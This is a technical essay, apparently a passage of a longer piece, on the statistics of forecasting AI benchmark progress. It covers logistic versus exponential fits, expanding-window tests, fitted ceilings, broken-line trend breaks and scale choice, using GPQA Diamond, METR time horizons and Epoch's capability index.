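| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 84 | +3.5 | +4.1 | +3.2 | +5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (update) | 5 June 2025 | 85 | −3.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +3.1 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 87 | −6.1 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +3.5 |

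The logarithm's residuals form three runs: two above the curve, then five below, then five above. If the same signs were in random order, three runs or fewer would occur about 1.5% of the time. Records aren't fully independent, because each has to beat the one before, so the true probability is somewhat higher. All four curves are too high for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and too low for o1 and the two records after it. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, which none of these smooth curves can fit.

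The exponential's error is typically small, but the curve overshoots the last two points, with residuals of −3.9 and −6.1. The overshoot that the blog post found on Mollick's chart was therefore already visible here in July 2025.

The GPQA Diamond scores don't establish that improvement in AI is slowing, although the post concludes that they are evidence of it. From o1 to Grok 4, the record rose by 18 points a year, well below the line's average of 28, but in log-odds it rose by 1.24 a year, close to the average of 1.33. Most of the slowdown in points is what a steady rise in log-odds would produce as scores approach 100%.

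### The expanding-window test

The methods so far judge a curve on the same points that shaped it. An expanding-window test judges it on later points:

1. Fit the curve to the earliest models only.
2. Predict the scores of later models and record the errors.
3. Add the next model, or the next group of models, to the fit.
4. Repeat until no later models are left, then average the errors.

A better way to test a curve meant for forecasting is to fit it to earlier models and predict the scores of later ones, because extra parameters then help only if they improve the predictions. The analyst has to decide how many models to start with and how far ahead to predict. In its comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI started with at least four or five data points and, before running the test, chose six months as its main forecast distance.

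The table shows the results of the test on the twelve GPQA Diamond records. Each row gives the typical error, in points, on all the records that came after the fit.

| Records in the fit | Latest record in the fit | Exponential | Line | Logistic | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | June 2024 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| 7 | September 2024 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| 8 | December 2024 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
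| 9 | February 2025 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.7 |

The exponential has the lowest average error, about 6 points, compared with 8 for the line, 9 for the logistic and 14 for the logarithm. But when fitted to all twelve records, it missed the October 2026 score by 79 points. It did well in the first two rows because reasoning models made scores rise faster than before, and only a curve that bends upwards could match that. Ignoring the ceiling could add little to its error in the test, because no record in the data was above 87%.

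The separate rows are more informative than the average because the exponential's errors grow in the later rows, while the other three curves' errors shrink. Before running the test, an analyst should also rule out curves that predict impossible scores, at least when forecasting scores near the ceiling.

Pimpale and colleagues compared ways of forecasting scores on six benchmarks. They sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. A logistic curve fitted directly to release date had a typical error of 12.5 points on frontier models.

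Two-step methods did better. They use a straight line to predict general capability from the release date, and then a logistic curve to predict the benchmark score from capability. One advantage is that the second step can use every model, because weaker models also help to show how capability relates to scores. The error was 9.5 points with Elo ratings as the measure of capability and 8.2 points with the first principal component. This gap is too small to decide between the two measures, because only frontier models counted towards the errors and some groups had very few of them.

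## Why a fitted ceiling or turning point is hard to trust

Scores from before a logistic curve's inflection point contain very little information about the date on which progress begins to slow (the inflection point) or the level at which it stops (the ceiling). A fitting program can still estimate both from such scores, but the estimates are unreliable.

### What early scores determine

With a floor of 0, the logistic curve is

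s = m / (1 + e^(−k(t − c)))

with ceiling m, steepness k and inflection date c. Long before c, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost the same as

s ≈ A e^(kt), with A = m e^(−kc)

This is an exponential. Early scores determine k and A, but many combinations of the inflection point m and the ceiling c give the same A. For example, doubling c and moving m later by ln 2 / k years leaves A unchanged.

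The ceiling affects early scores only by slightly slowing their growth. A logistic curve with height s and ceiling m grows at a rate of k(1 − s/m) relative to its height, where k is the relative rate when s is close to zero. When the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its relative growth rate is 10% below k. To estimate the ceiling, an analyst has to detect this small change in a few noisy scores.

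The table compares three curves that all pass through 5.0% in year 0 and 12.5% in year 1.

| Year | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% | No ceiling (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 41.3 | 51.3 | 78.1 |
| 4 | 51.9 | 74.1 | 195.3 |

In year 2, the two logistic curves are 2 points apart. On a test with 198 questions, a score in that range has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so we can't tell from the result which curve is right. By year 3 the gap is 10 points, which is large enough to notice. But the lower curve passed its inflection point at year 2.3 and the upper one just before year 3, so we can begin to identify the ceiling only after growth has started to slow.

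Three scores, each a year apart, are just enough to calculate the ceiling exactly. The reciprocal of a logistic curve, u = 1/s, falls exponentially towards 1/m, which leads to

1/m = (u₀u₂ − u₁²) / (u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

The next table keeps the first two scores at 5.0 and 12.5 and changes only the third.

| Score in year 2 | Ceiling | Inflection point (year) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 42 | 1.8 |
| 27 | 76 | 2.6 |
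| 30 | 275 | 4.2 |
| 31.25 or more | None | None |

Changing the third score by about one standard error in either direction moves the fitted ceiling from 76 to 42 or 275. A percentage score can't reach 275, but a fitting program can return that value unless the analyst sets a limit. On a scale with no maximum, such as the time horizon, the number would not look wrong.

METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to time horizons partly because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also says it has seen no sign of the exponential slowing down. The first argument shows that the ceiling is unknown but doesn't rule one out, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit early data as well as an exponential does.

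### GPQA Diamond in June 2024

The same problem appears in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores. By June 2024, six models had set records, from GPT-4 at 31% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 54%. The table shows logistic curves fitted to the log-odds of these six scores, each with a floor of 0 and one of three assumed ceilings. The last row shows an exponential fitted to the logarithms of the scores.

| Assumed ceiling | Typical miss (points) | Inflection point | Forecast for 9 July 2025 (%) |
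|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | May 2023 | 59 |
| 80% | 1.3 | October 2023 | 68 |
| 100% | 1.4 | April 2024 | 73 |
| None | 1.5 | None | 89 |

All four curves fit about equally well. An analyst could have used the first curve to argue that models were almost as good at graduate-level science as they would ever be, and that progress had been slowing for a year. The recent scores would have seemed to support this, since GPT-4o scored only 2 points higher than Claude 3 Opus.

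Less than three months later, o1-mini scored 62%, above the 60% ceiling. Grok 4 reached 87% on 9 July 2025, far above all three logistic forecasts. Even the curve with the correct nominal ceiling was 14 points too low, because scores rose faster with the arrival of reasoning models. Knowing the ceiling therefore removes one source of error, but the pace of improvement can still change before scores reach it.

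### Three kinds of ceiling

Scores can level off because they have reached the maximum the test allows, because the remaining questions are faulty, or because the technology can't do any better. The first two limits belong to the benchmark, and analysts can find them by reading the scoring rules and checking the questions, without looking at model release dates. Epoch AI, for example, reviewed FrontierMath and put the ceiling of the first version of tiers 1–3 at 57%. If scores had levelled off there, this would have shown only that models had solved nearly all the sound problems.

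A limit of the technology is much harder to establish. If scores stop rising well below the test's own ceiling, current methods may be unable to raise them further, but developers may also have stopped working on that kind of task, or the testers' setup may be keeping the models from performing as well as they can. Repairing the test or improving the setup can rule out some of these explanations, but fitting a curve to the original scores can't, because the curve has the same shape whatever the cause.

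Faults in the benchmark caused at least part of the plateau in SWE-bench Verified scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI analysis of the tasks that models often failed. Many of these tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how common saturation is and what goes with it. They took the five best scores on each benchmark and calculated

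saturation index = e^(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means the top five scores are very close together compared with the expected noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

The standard error uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. A test with 198 questions then counts as if it had about 14. If the best model scores 95% on it and the fifth best scores 93%, the standard error is 8.9 points, R is 0.22 and the index is 0.95. With all 198 questions, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the index would be 0.49.

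Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters. The two versions ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but put only 18% of them in the same one of five saturation categories. The ranking is therefore more dependable than their main count of 29 out of 60 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, which depends heavily on the settings.

The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five models that all scored between 28% and 30% on the 198-question test would get an index of 0.99, although most of the test remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for scores near the ceiling, but the index can't separate the two. They note that a new type of model, such as the first reasoning models, can make a stagnant benchmark useful again.

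Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included other properties of the benchmarks, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as one would expect if they measure small differences better.

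Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The study compares benchmarks at one point in time and doesn't follow each one over its life, so it can't be used to predict how long a new test will last. But a high share of recent benchmarks were saturated, which suggests that two years is often enough for the top scores to bunch together. Score charts therefore commonly end in a flat stretch, which by itself is weak evidence about the limits of AI.

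### Has the time horizon passed its turning point?

The time horizon has no fixed maximum, so a fitted ceiling on it looks more like a claim about the technology. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported levelling off about as well as exponential growth. Their logistic curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, five months before the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the latest model in the fit. METR had fitted a logistic curve to earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

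The curve's typical error was 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential, but errors measured in minutes mostly reflect how well a curve fits the latest models. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, an error of 5 minutes would be more than half of its 8.5-minute horizon.

METR's logarithmic fit has the opposite weakness. METR reports an R² of 0.98, which means the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But by METR's trend, the horizon doubled more than eleven times between GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With that much growth in the data, R² would hardly have changed if the last few models had fallen half a doubling below the line. The high R² is therefore a poor test for a recent slowdown, because it mostly reflects growth over the whole period.

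A logistic curve has an inflection point when the horizon is plotted in minutes, but not when it is plotted on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, its slope is k(1 − s/m), which falls from the start as the horizon s rises towards the ceiling m. By the time the curve in minutes reaches its inflection point, this slope has halved, so the horizon takes twice as long to double as it did at the start. But in METR's data, the doubling time got shorter over the long run. On the task set that Ge and colleagues used, the horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period, but every 165 days from 2023 onwards. A single logistic curve can match the most recent models, but it doesn't explain why growth sped up before them.

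### A model with two waves

Ge and colleagues' second model does offer an explanation. It separates a model's basic ability, which comes from training on more data with more computing power, from its ability to reason step by step:

horizon = γ₁ × base(t) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(t))

Both base(t) and reasoning(t) are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1. The reasoning term applies only to reasoning models, and γ₂ sets how much it can add. If γ₂ were 9, for example, the factor by which reasoning multiplies the horizon would level off at ten.

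In this model, basic ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models appeared. The second wave then kept the horizon rising. Ge and colleagues put that wave's inflection point at 6 June 2026, and expected growth to level off afterwards unless there was another breakthrough of similar size.

Ge and colleagues also proved a more general result about technologies that multiply each other's effects. If several logistic curves have evenly spaced inflection points, their product first grows exponentially, then grows at a falling rate, and levels off after the last inflection point. This happens because growth rates add up when quantities are multiplied. The product of four identical curves starts with four times the growth rate of one, and each curve that levels off removes a quarter of that rate. Steady exponential growth would need new curves to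 keep arriving, and Ge and colleagues interpret METR's forecast as one in which they do.

The idea is plausible, but the data can't determine when the second wave will end. The last model in the data came out in November 2025, more than six months before the estimated inflection point. Estimates of the reasoning curve's height and timing therefore depend on its early part, where many combinations of the two fit almost equally well.

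The comparison of errors doesn't settle whether growth is logistic either. The two-wave model had a mean squared error of 204. When Ge and colleagues replaced both logistic curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, which they took as a sign that logistic growth was more plausible. But making the reasoning term very small brings the exponential version as close as we like to METR's plain exponential. It should therefore be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve, yet its error was more than eight times METR's.

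This is probably because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-wave models to the language models' successes and failures on individual tasks, and only afterwards measured the errors in minutes. A curve that fits the successes and failures well can still have large errors in minutes. They acknowledge this problem. They present levelling off as an alternative worth considering, and describe continued exponential growth as plausible too.

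### What happened to the horizon afterwards

Their single logistic curve already looked doubtful before the paper appeared. Its ceiling is twice its height on 6 June 2025, which we can estimate from the horizons of models released around then. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, lists METR's figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3 hours 20 minutes.

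METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the paper. The model's horizon was about five hours, according to Cotra, which was well above the ceiling. One noisy estimate isn't conclusive, especially since METR's task set at the time had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but the next Claude model's horizon was even longer.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval that starts at 5.3 hours. METR's new tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the logistic ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.2 hours, just below the interval. An exponential trend starting from GPT-5 gives about 6.5 hours for early February 2026 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 9.3 hours if it doubles every 131 days. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the single logistic curve, but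 the interval is too wide to choose between the two exponentials.

The two-wave model takes longer to test, because its projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, so METR's November 2026 update is the first useful test of it. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially, with weaker results on tasks that need judgement.

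This counts against a plateau soon after June 2026. It doesn't rule out the two-wave model, because a logistic curve keeps rising after its inflection point and only five months had passed. The tasks have also changed, so the new horizons can't be compared directly with the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the old horizons. A proper test would be to score the same models on the same tasks and check whether doubling times lengthened after the summer of 2026.

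### Turning points also depend on the units

Even a well-measured slowdown in a score may not be a slowdown in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about AI "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each added unit represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. No existing measure of AI capability is known to have this property. Stretching one part of a scale and squeezing another can create, move or remove an inflection point without changing the order of the models.

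The time horizon seems to stretch in this way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. Fithian instead fitted the relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes.

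A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability rose steadily, METR's chart would show the horizon growing quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and more slowly after that. An analyst could mistake this slowdown for the start of a plateau. If the horizon instead keeps doubling at the same pace past 30 minutes, ability measured by task difficulty is rising faster than before.

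Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

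An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor also multiplies a fitted ceiling by that factor, but it doesn't change the date of the inflection point. An error that varies with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks had gone to more skilled people. If they had, those people's faster times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. The newest models' horizons would then be too short relative to those of older models, and a steady exponential could appear to bend towards a ceiling.

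## Testing the window, single models and breaks in the trend

The slope of a fitted line depends on which models go into the fit. The table shows straight lines fitted by least squares to different sets of records from the September 2026 ECI table.

| Records in the fit | Period | Number | Slope (ECI points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since GPT-4 | March 2023 – June 2026 | 18 | 13.6 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 – June 2026 | 13 | 14.2 |
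| First seven reasoning models | September 2024 – October 2025 | 7 | 12.7 |
| Last six reasoning models | November 2025 – June 2026 | 6 | 17.4 |
| Before reasoning models | March 2023 – June 2024 | 5 | 2.3 |
| The same, without GPT-4 | February – June 2024 | 4 | 11.5 |

Someone who fitted the last six records separately from the first seven could report that progress had sped up from 13 points a year to 17. The usual formula gives standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6 points for these slopes, so the difference of 4.7 is a little over twice its standard error. That would be suggestive if the analyst had picked the dividing date in advance. But the first group ends with GPT-5 Pro, which scored 2.2 points below the line through all 13 records and so pulls the first slope down. Moving it to the second group changes the slopes to 14.0 and 18.3, and leaving it out gives 14.0 and 17.4.

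The choice of window matters just as much for METR's time horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The horizon grows 6.5-fold in a year at the 2025 rate and 3.3-fold at the historical rate.

Such differences could have practical consequences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a warning level at which a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months, and uses the ECI to measure the trend. To reach that level, the index would have to rise by 16 points in three months if the baseline is 12.7 points a year, or by 22 points if it is 17.4.

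### How one model can set the slope

GPT-4 has an extreme effect on the five early records because it came out almost a year before the other four. Statisticians measure this kind of influence by a point's leverage:

leverage = 1/n + (t − average date)² / (sum of all squared distances from the average date)

GPT-4 came out 327 days before the average date of the five records, which gives it a leverage of 0.96. Raising its score by one point would raise the line on its release date by 0.96 points. The line therefore passes almost exactly through GPT-4, whatever the other four models scored. Leaving out any one of those four still gives a slope between 1.6 and 2.4.

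The slope of 11.5 isn't necessarily the better estimate, because it rests on four models released within 16 weeks, whose scores span 3.5 points. It describes only the rise, while the other slope also includes the long flat step before it. Five records are too few to say which slope was typical of the time.

The slope for the 13 reasoning-model records is much less sensitive to leaving out a single model. It falls to 13.8 without GPT-5.5 Pro and rises to 14.6 without o1, and leaving out any other model changes it by less.

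### A routine for checking a slope

These checks take a few minutes with a short program:

1. Move the start and end of the window, one record at a time, and refit the line.
2. Put all the records back, then leave out one model at a time.
3. Resample the data many times and refit the line to each sample.
4. Repeat the fit with other ways of preparing the frontier, such as one value per day instead of one per record.
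5. Report the range of slopes along with the main estimate, and name any model or date that changes the conclusion.

The third step is the bootstrap. A program draws 13 times from the list of 13 records, putting each record back after drawing it, so some records appear two or three times and others not at all. It fits a line to the sample, stores the slope and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 90% of the stored slopes is the bootstrap range.

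Each record is missing from about 35% of the samples, so the bootstrap also tests the influence of single models. It works poorly on very small sets. With the five early records, GPT-4 would be missing from a third of the samples, and the slopes would form one cluster near 2 and another near 11. The range would run from one cluster to the other, though few samples would give a slope in between.

An analyst also has to decide what to resample. Resampling the records shows how much the slope depends on which models were released, but it treats their scores as exact. Epoch AI's 500 refits for the September 2026 trends use re-estimated scores to allow for errors. METR resamples the tasks behind each time horizon, drawing first from families of similar tasks, then from tasks within each family, and finally from the model's attempts at each task. Drawing tasks one by one would treat similar tasks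 as independent evidence and make the range too narrow.

Repeating METR's trend with the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon is a less independent check than it looks, because, as METR points out, both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Better performance on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the whole curve.

For the reasoning models, the routine supports a statement such as "about 14 points a year, and between 13 and 17 in most windows". In earlier work covering a longer period, Ho and colleagues estimated a similar rate of 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which converts to about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16).

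### How a broken-line fit finds a date

Instead of choosing a dividing date by hand, an analyst can fit a line with one bend and let the data choose where it goes. The formula is

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

where τ is the date of the break. The last term is zero until τ and then grows steadily, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it, and the two pieces meet at τ. For a fixed τ this is an ordinary least-squares problem. The program therefore tries many values of τ, solves for a, b and c each time, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

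In December 2025, Epoch AI searched for a break in the trend across 17 frontier models, from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It tried 5,000 dates and left out the first and last tenths of the period, where too few models would lie on one side of the break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after. A similar search on METR's time horizon found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

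The next table repeats the calculation on the same 17 models for a few dates.

| Break date | Sum of squared residuals | AIC | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one line) | 237 | 48.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 14 March 2023 (GPT-4) | 216 | 51.2 | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| 29 February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 141 | 44.0 | 8.1 | 15.2 |
| 8 April 2024 (best fit) | 138 | 43.6 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 20 June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 144 | 44.3 | 8.7 | 16.1 |
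| 12 September 2024 (o1-mini) | 159 | 46.0 | 9.1 | 16.8 |

A break at any date from late February to late June fits almost equally well, so "April 2024" is far too precise. Even a break on the day the first reasoning models came out has an AIC only 2.4 higher than the best. The December file also mixes up two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score becomes a record, the best break moves to mid-May and the slopes become 8.2 and 16.3.

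There is stronger evidence that the trend bent at all. The broken line's AIC is 5.2 lower than the single line's, which makes it about 13 times as likely to be the better approximation. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 samples from the 17 models. The broken line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

But 17 points are few for a formula with four parameters. The small-sample correction shrinks the lead from 5.2 to between 1.6 and 2.7, depending on whether the scatter counts as a parameter. Counting the break date as one ordinary parameter probably also makes the penalty too small, because a search through thousands of dates has many chances to find one that fits the noise.

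Epoch AI ran a separate bootstrap for the size and date of the break, resampling the whole dataset and working out a new frontier each time. This is a harder test than resampling the 17 records, because other models can take the place of a missing record. If GPT-4 is missing, for example, its weaker June 2023 version takes its place on the frontier. The 90% ranges for the slope were 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. The ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.3 to 3.1, and the date of the break from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

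### A bend in April or a jump in September?

The whole range of dates falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. Taken literally, this means the speed-up started before reasoning models were available, so something else must have caused it.

But the formula requires the two pieces to meet. If scores jump on one day and then rise faster, a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's two trend lines from September 2026 show how large this effect can be. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. If extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out.

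We can test this on the 17 models from December by splitting them on 12 September 2024 and fitting a separate line to each side. The slopes are 8.3 and 13.5, with a jump of 4.7 points between the lines. The sum of squared residuals is 133, slightly less than the 138 for the bend in April, and both fits have four adjustable parameters. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the change was gradual in the spring or sudden in September, so the early break date is only weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

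### Eight curves on four measures

In December, Epoch AI compared the broken line only with a single straight line. A smooth curve that bends upwards might have fitted just as well without any break. Epoch AI left that comparison for later and made it in its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*

The report tested eight formulas. Three consisted of straight lines: one line for all models, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line with at most one break. The other five were smooth curves that could speed up, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each of them to four measures:

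- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- a mathematics index built from FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and several sets of competition problems;
- an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI ran an expanding-window test on all four preparations of the frontier and judged the formulas mainly by their six-month errors. Because such tests often produce a narrow winner that depends on one model, Epoch AI reran the comparison after removing one data point at a time, or a tenth of the daily values at a time. It counted a formula among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. With fewer than 20 records, a formula can meet that standard by beating the overall winner in a single rerun.

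Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had. On each single measure, though, several of the upward-bending curves also forecast well. The contest is good evidence that progress was faster than one straight line would imply, but it doesn't show whether the pace changed once or keeps rising. Those two possibilities lead to very different forecasts several years ahead.

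WeirdML showed no speed-up, perhaps because its short early record makes a break hard to detect, but progress may also really differ between tasks. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress there may have been faster than elsewhere. The three measures also overlap, because FrontierMath is included in both the ECI and the mathematics index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

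The label "reasoning" is imprecise. Over the same few months, developers also made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and let models use more computing power for each answer. We can't tell from a change in the trend in late 2024 which of these was responsible.

### The September 2026 update without GPT-4

Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives separate slopes for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The slope for reasoning models, 14 points a year, passes the checks above fairly well. The slope for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, depends heavily on a single model, as does the slope of the five early records. GPT-4 starts the non-reasoning series almost a year before the next model, and leaving it out raises the slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Leaving out any one of the other nine records instead gives a slope between 5.8 and 6.4.

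Errors in GPT-4's score can't explain this. The line through the other nine models, extended back to March 2023, reaches only 116, while GPT-4 scored 126, with a 90% interval that starts at 121. GPT-4 was far ahead of the trend in the other models, and anyone fitting a trend has to decide whether to treat its long lead as part of it.

Epoch AI starts the series with GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the standard data. The older models in the December file offer some support for a slow period. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 in February 2024, a rise of about 4 points a year. But Gopher scored 104.0 in December 2021, three months before GPT-3.5, and starting from Gopher would make the early pace look much faster. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

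The pace since late 2024 is therefore known much better than the pace before it. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 if the earlier pace was 10.8 points a year, or 2.2 if it was 6.4. Both factors are within the range from Epoch AI's December bootstrap.

### Does "faster" depend on the scale?

These comparisons assume that a one-point gain at 125 represents as much progress as a one-point gain at 155, so Lewis's objection about equal units applies here too. The ECI's spacing comes from the logistic formula that links capability to benchmark scores. Other formulas that fit the scores about as well would give nearly the same ranking but space the models differently.

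The change of pace between the non-reasoning line, with a slope of 6.4, and the reasoning line, with a slope of 14.2, depends on how the scale is spaced. If each point below 137 counted as 2.2 points, no model would change rank, but the non-reasoning line would rise about as fast as the reasoning line.

The stretch would not remove the jump between the two lines, however. The gap in September 2024 would grow from 4.7 points to about 10, because nearly all of it lies below 137. No non-reasoning model in the table matched o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later, and that delay is the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The jump is therefore a safer finding than the ratio of the slopes.

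One reply to Lewis is to convert the index into units that are meaningful on their own. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula converts a gain of 6.4 ECI points a year into a time horizon that doubles about every eight months, and a gain of 14.2 points a year into one that doubles about every four months. Doubling times are easier to picture, but the formula is based on models available in 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

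Lewis doubts that time horizons solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If each added minute were an equal amount of progress, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, so most analysts use the logarithm of the horizon. But the logarithm is also a choice of scale, and it makes "faster" mean a shorter doubling time rather than more minutes gained each year.

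### A possible flaw shared by both measures

Growth in both the ECI and the time horizon sped up in 2024. Lewis suggests that the same measurement problem may have affected both, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

The time horizon combines sets of tasks of very different lengths. The shortest are single steps in software work that take a person seconds or minutes, and most of the others are longer projects. A project succeeds only if many steps go right, so a small gain in reliability on each step can greatly raise the success rate on the whole project. Steady improvement would then raise scores slowly while models were still mastering the short tasks and faster once they reached the projects. METR's scores do start to rise faster at about 25%, which is roughly the score where models have completed the short tasks.

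A test on Claude Opus 4.6 shows that joining the two sets can distort a horizon. Changing the model's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, even though it now has more successes, because the success curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis suggests that adding benchmarks released from 2024 onwards may have tilted the ECI towards the skills that were improving fastest. Many of these benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Their slopes in the ECI formula are also about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks, so they separate models over a narrower range of ability. WeirdML, a single test with a gentler slope, showed no speed-up, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

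Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the ECI formula already allows for their steeper slopes and the speed-up is real. Lewis didn't refit the index to older or newer benchmarks alone, because with so few scores a real change of pace could fail to show up.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data lets difficulty rise unevenly with human working time and estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from a simpler method close to METR's. The way METR converts minutes to difficulty is therefore unlikely to have created the overall shape of the trend. But their formula gives every task the same slope, so the analysis can't rule out the difference Lewis describes between short tasks and projects.

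A more direct test would track reasoning and non-reasoning models on one fixed set of tasks that vary enough in difficulty to keep both groups' scores off the floor and the ceiling. Few benchmarks cover such a range.

### Errors in human times

METR's trend also depends on how long people take to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in those times and tried counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out.

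| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, correcting the error adds the same amount to the logarithm of each one, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope. The correction does shift the date at which models reach any given horizon. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts that date by about five months. Counting failed attempts shifts it by seven to ten weeks.

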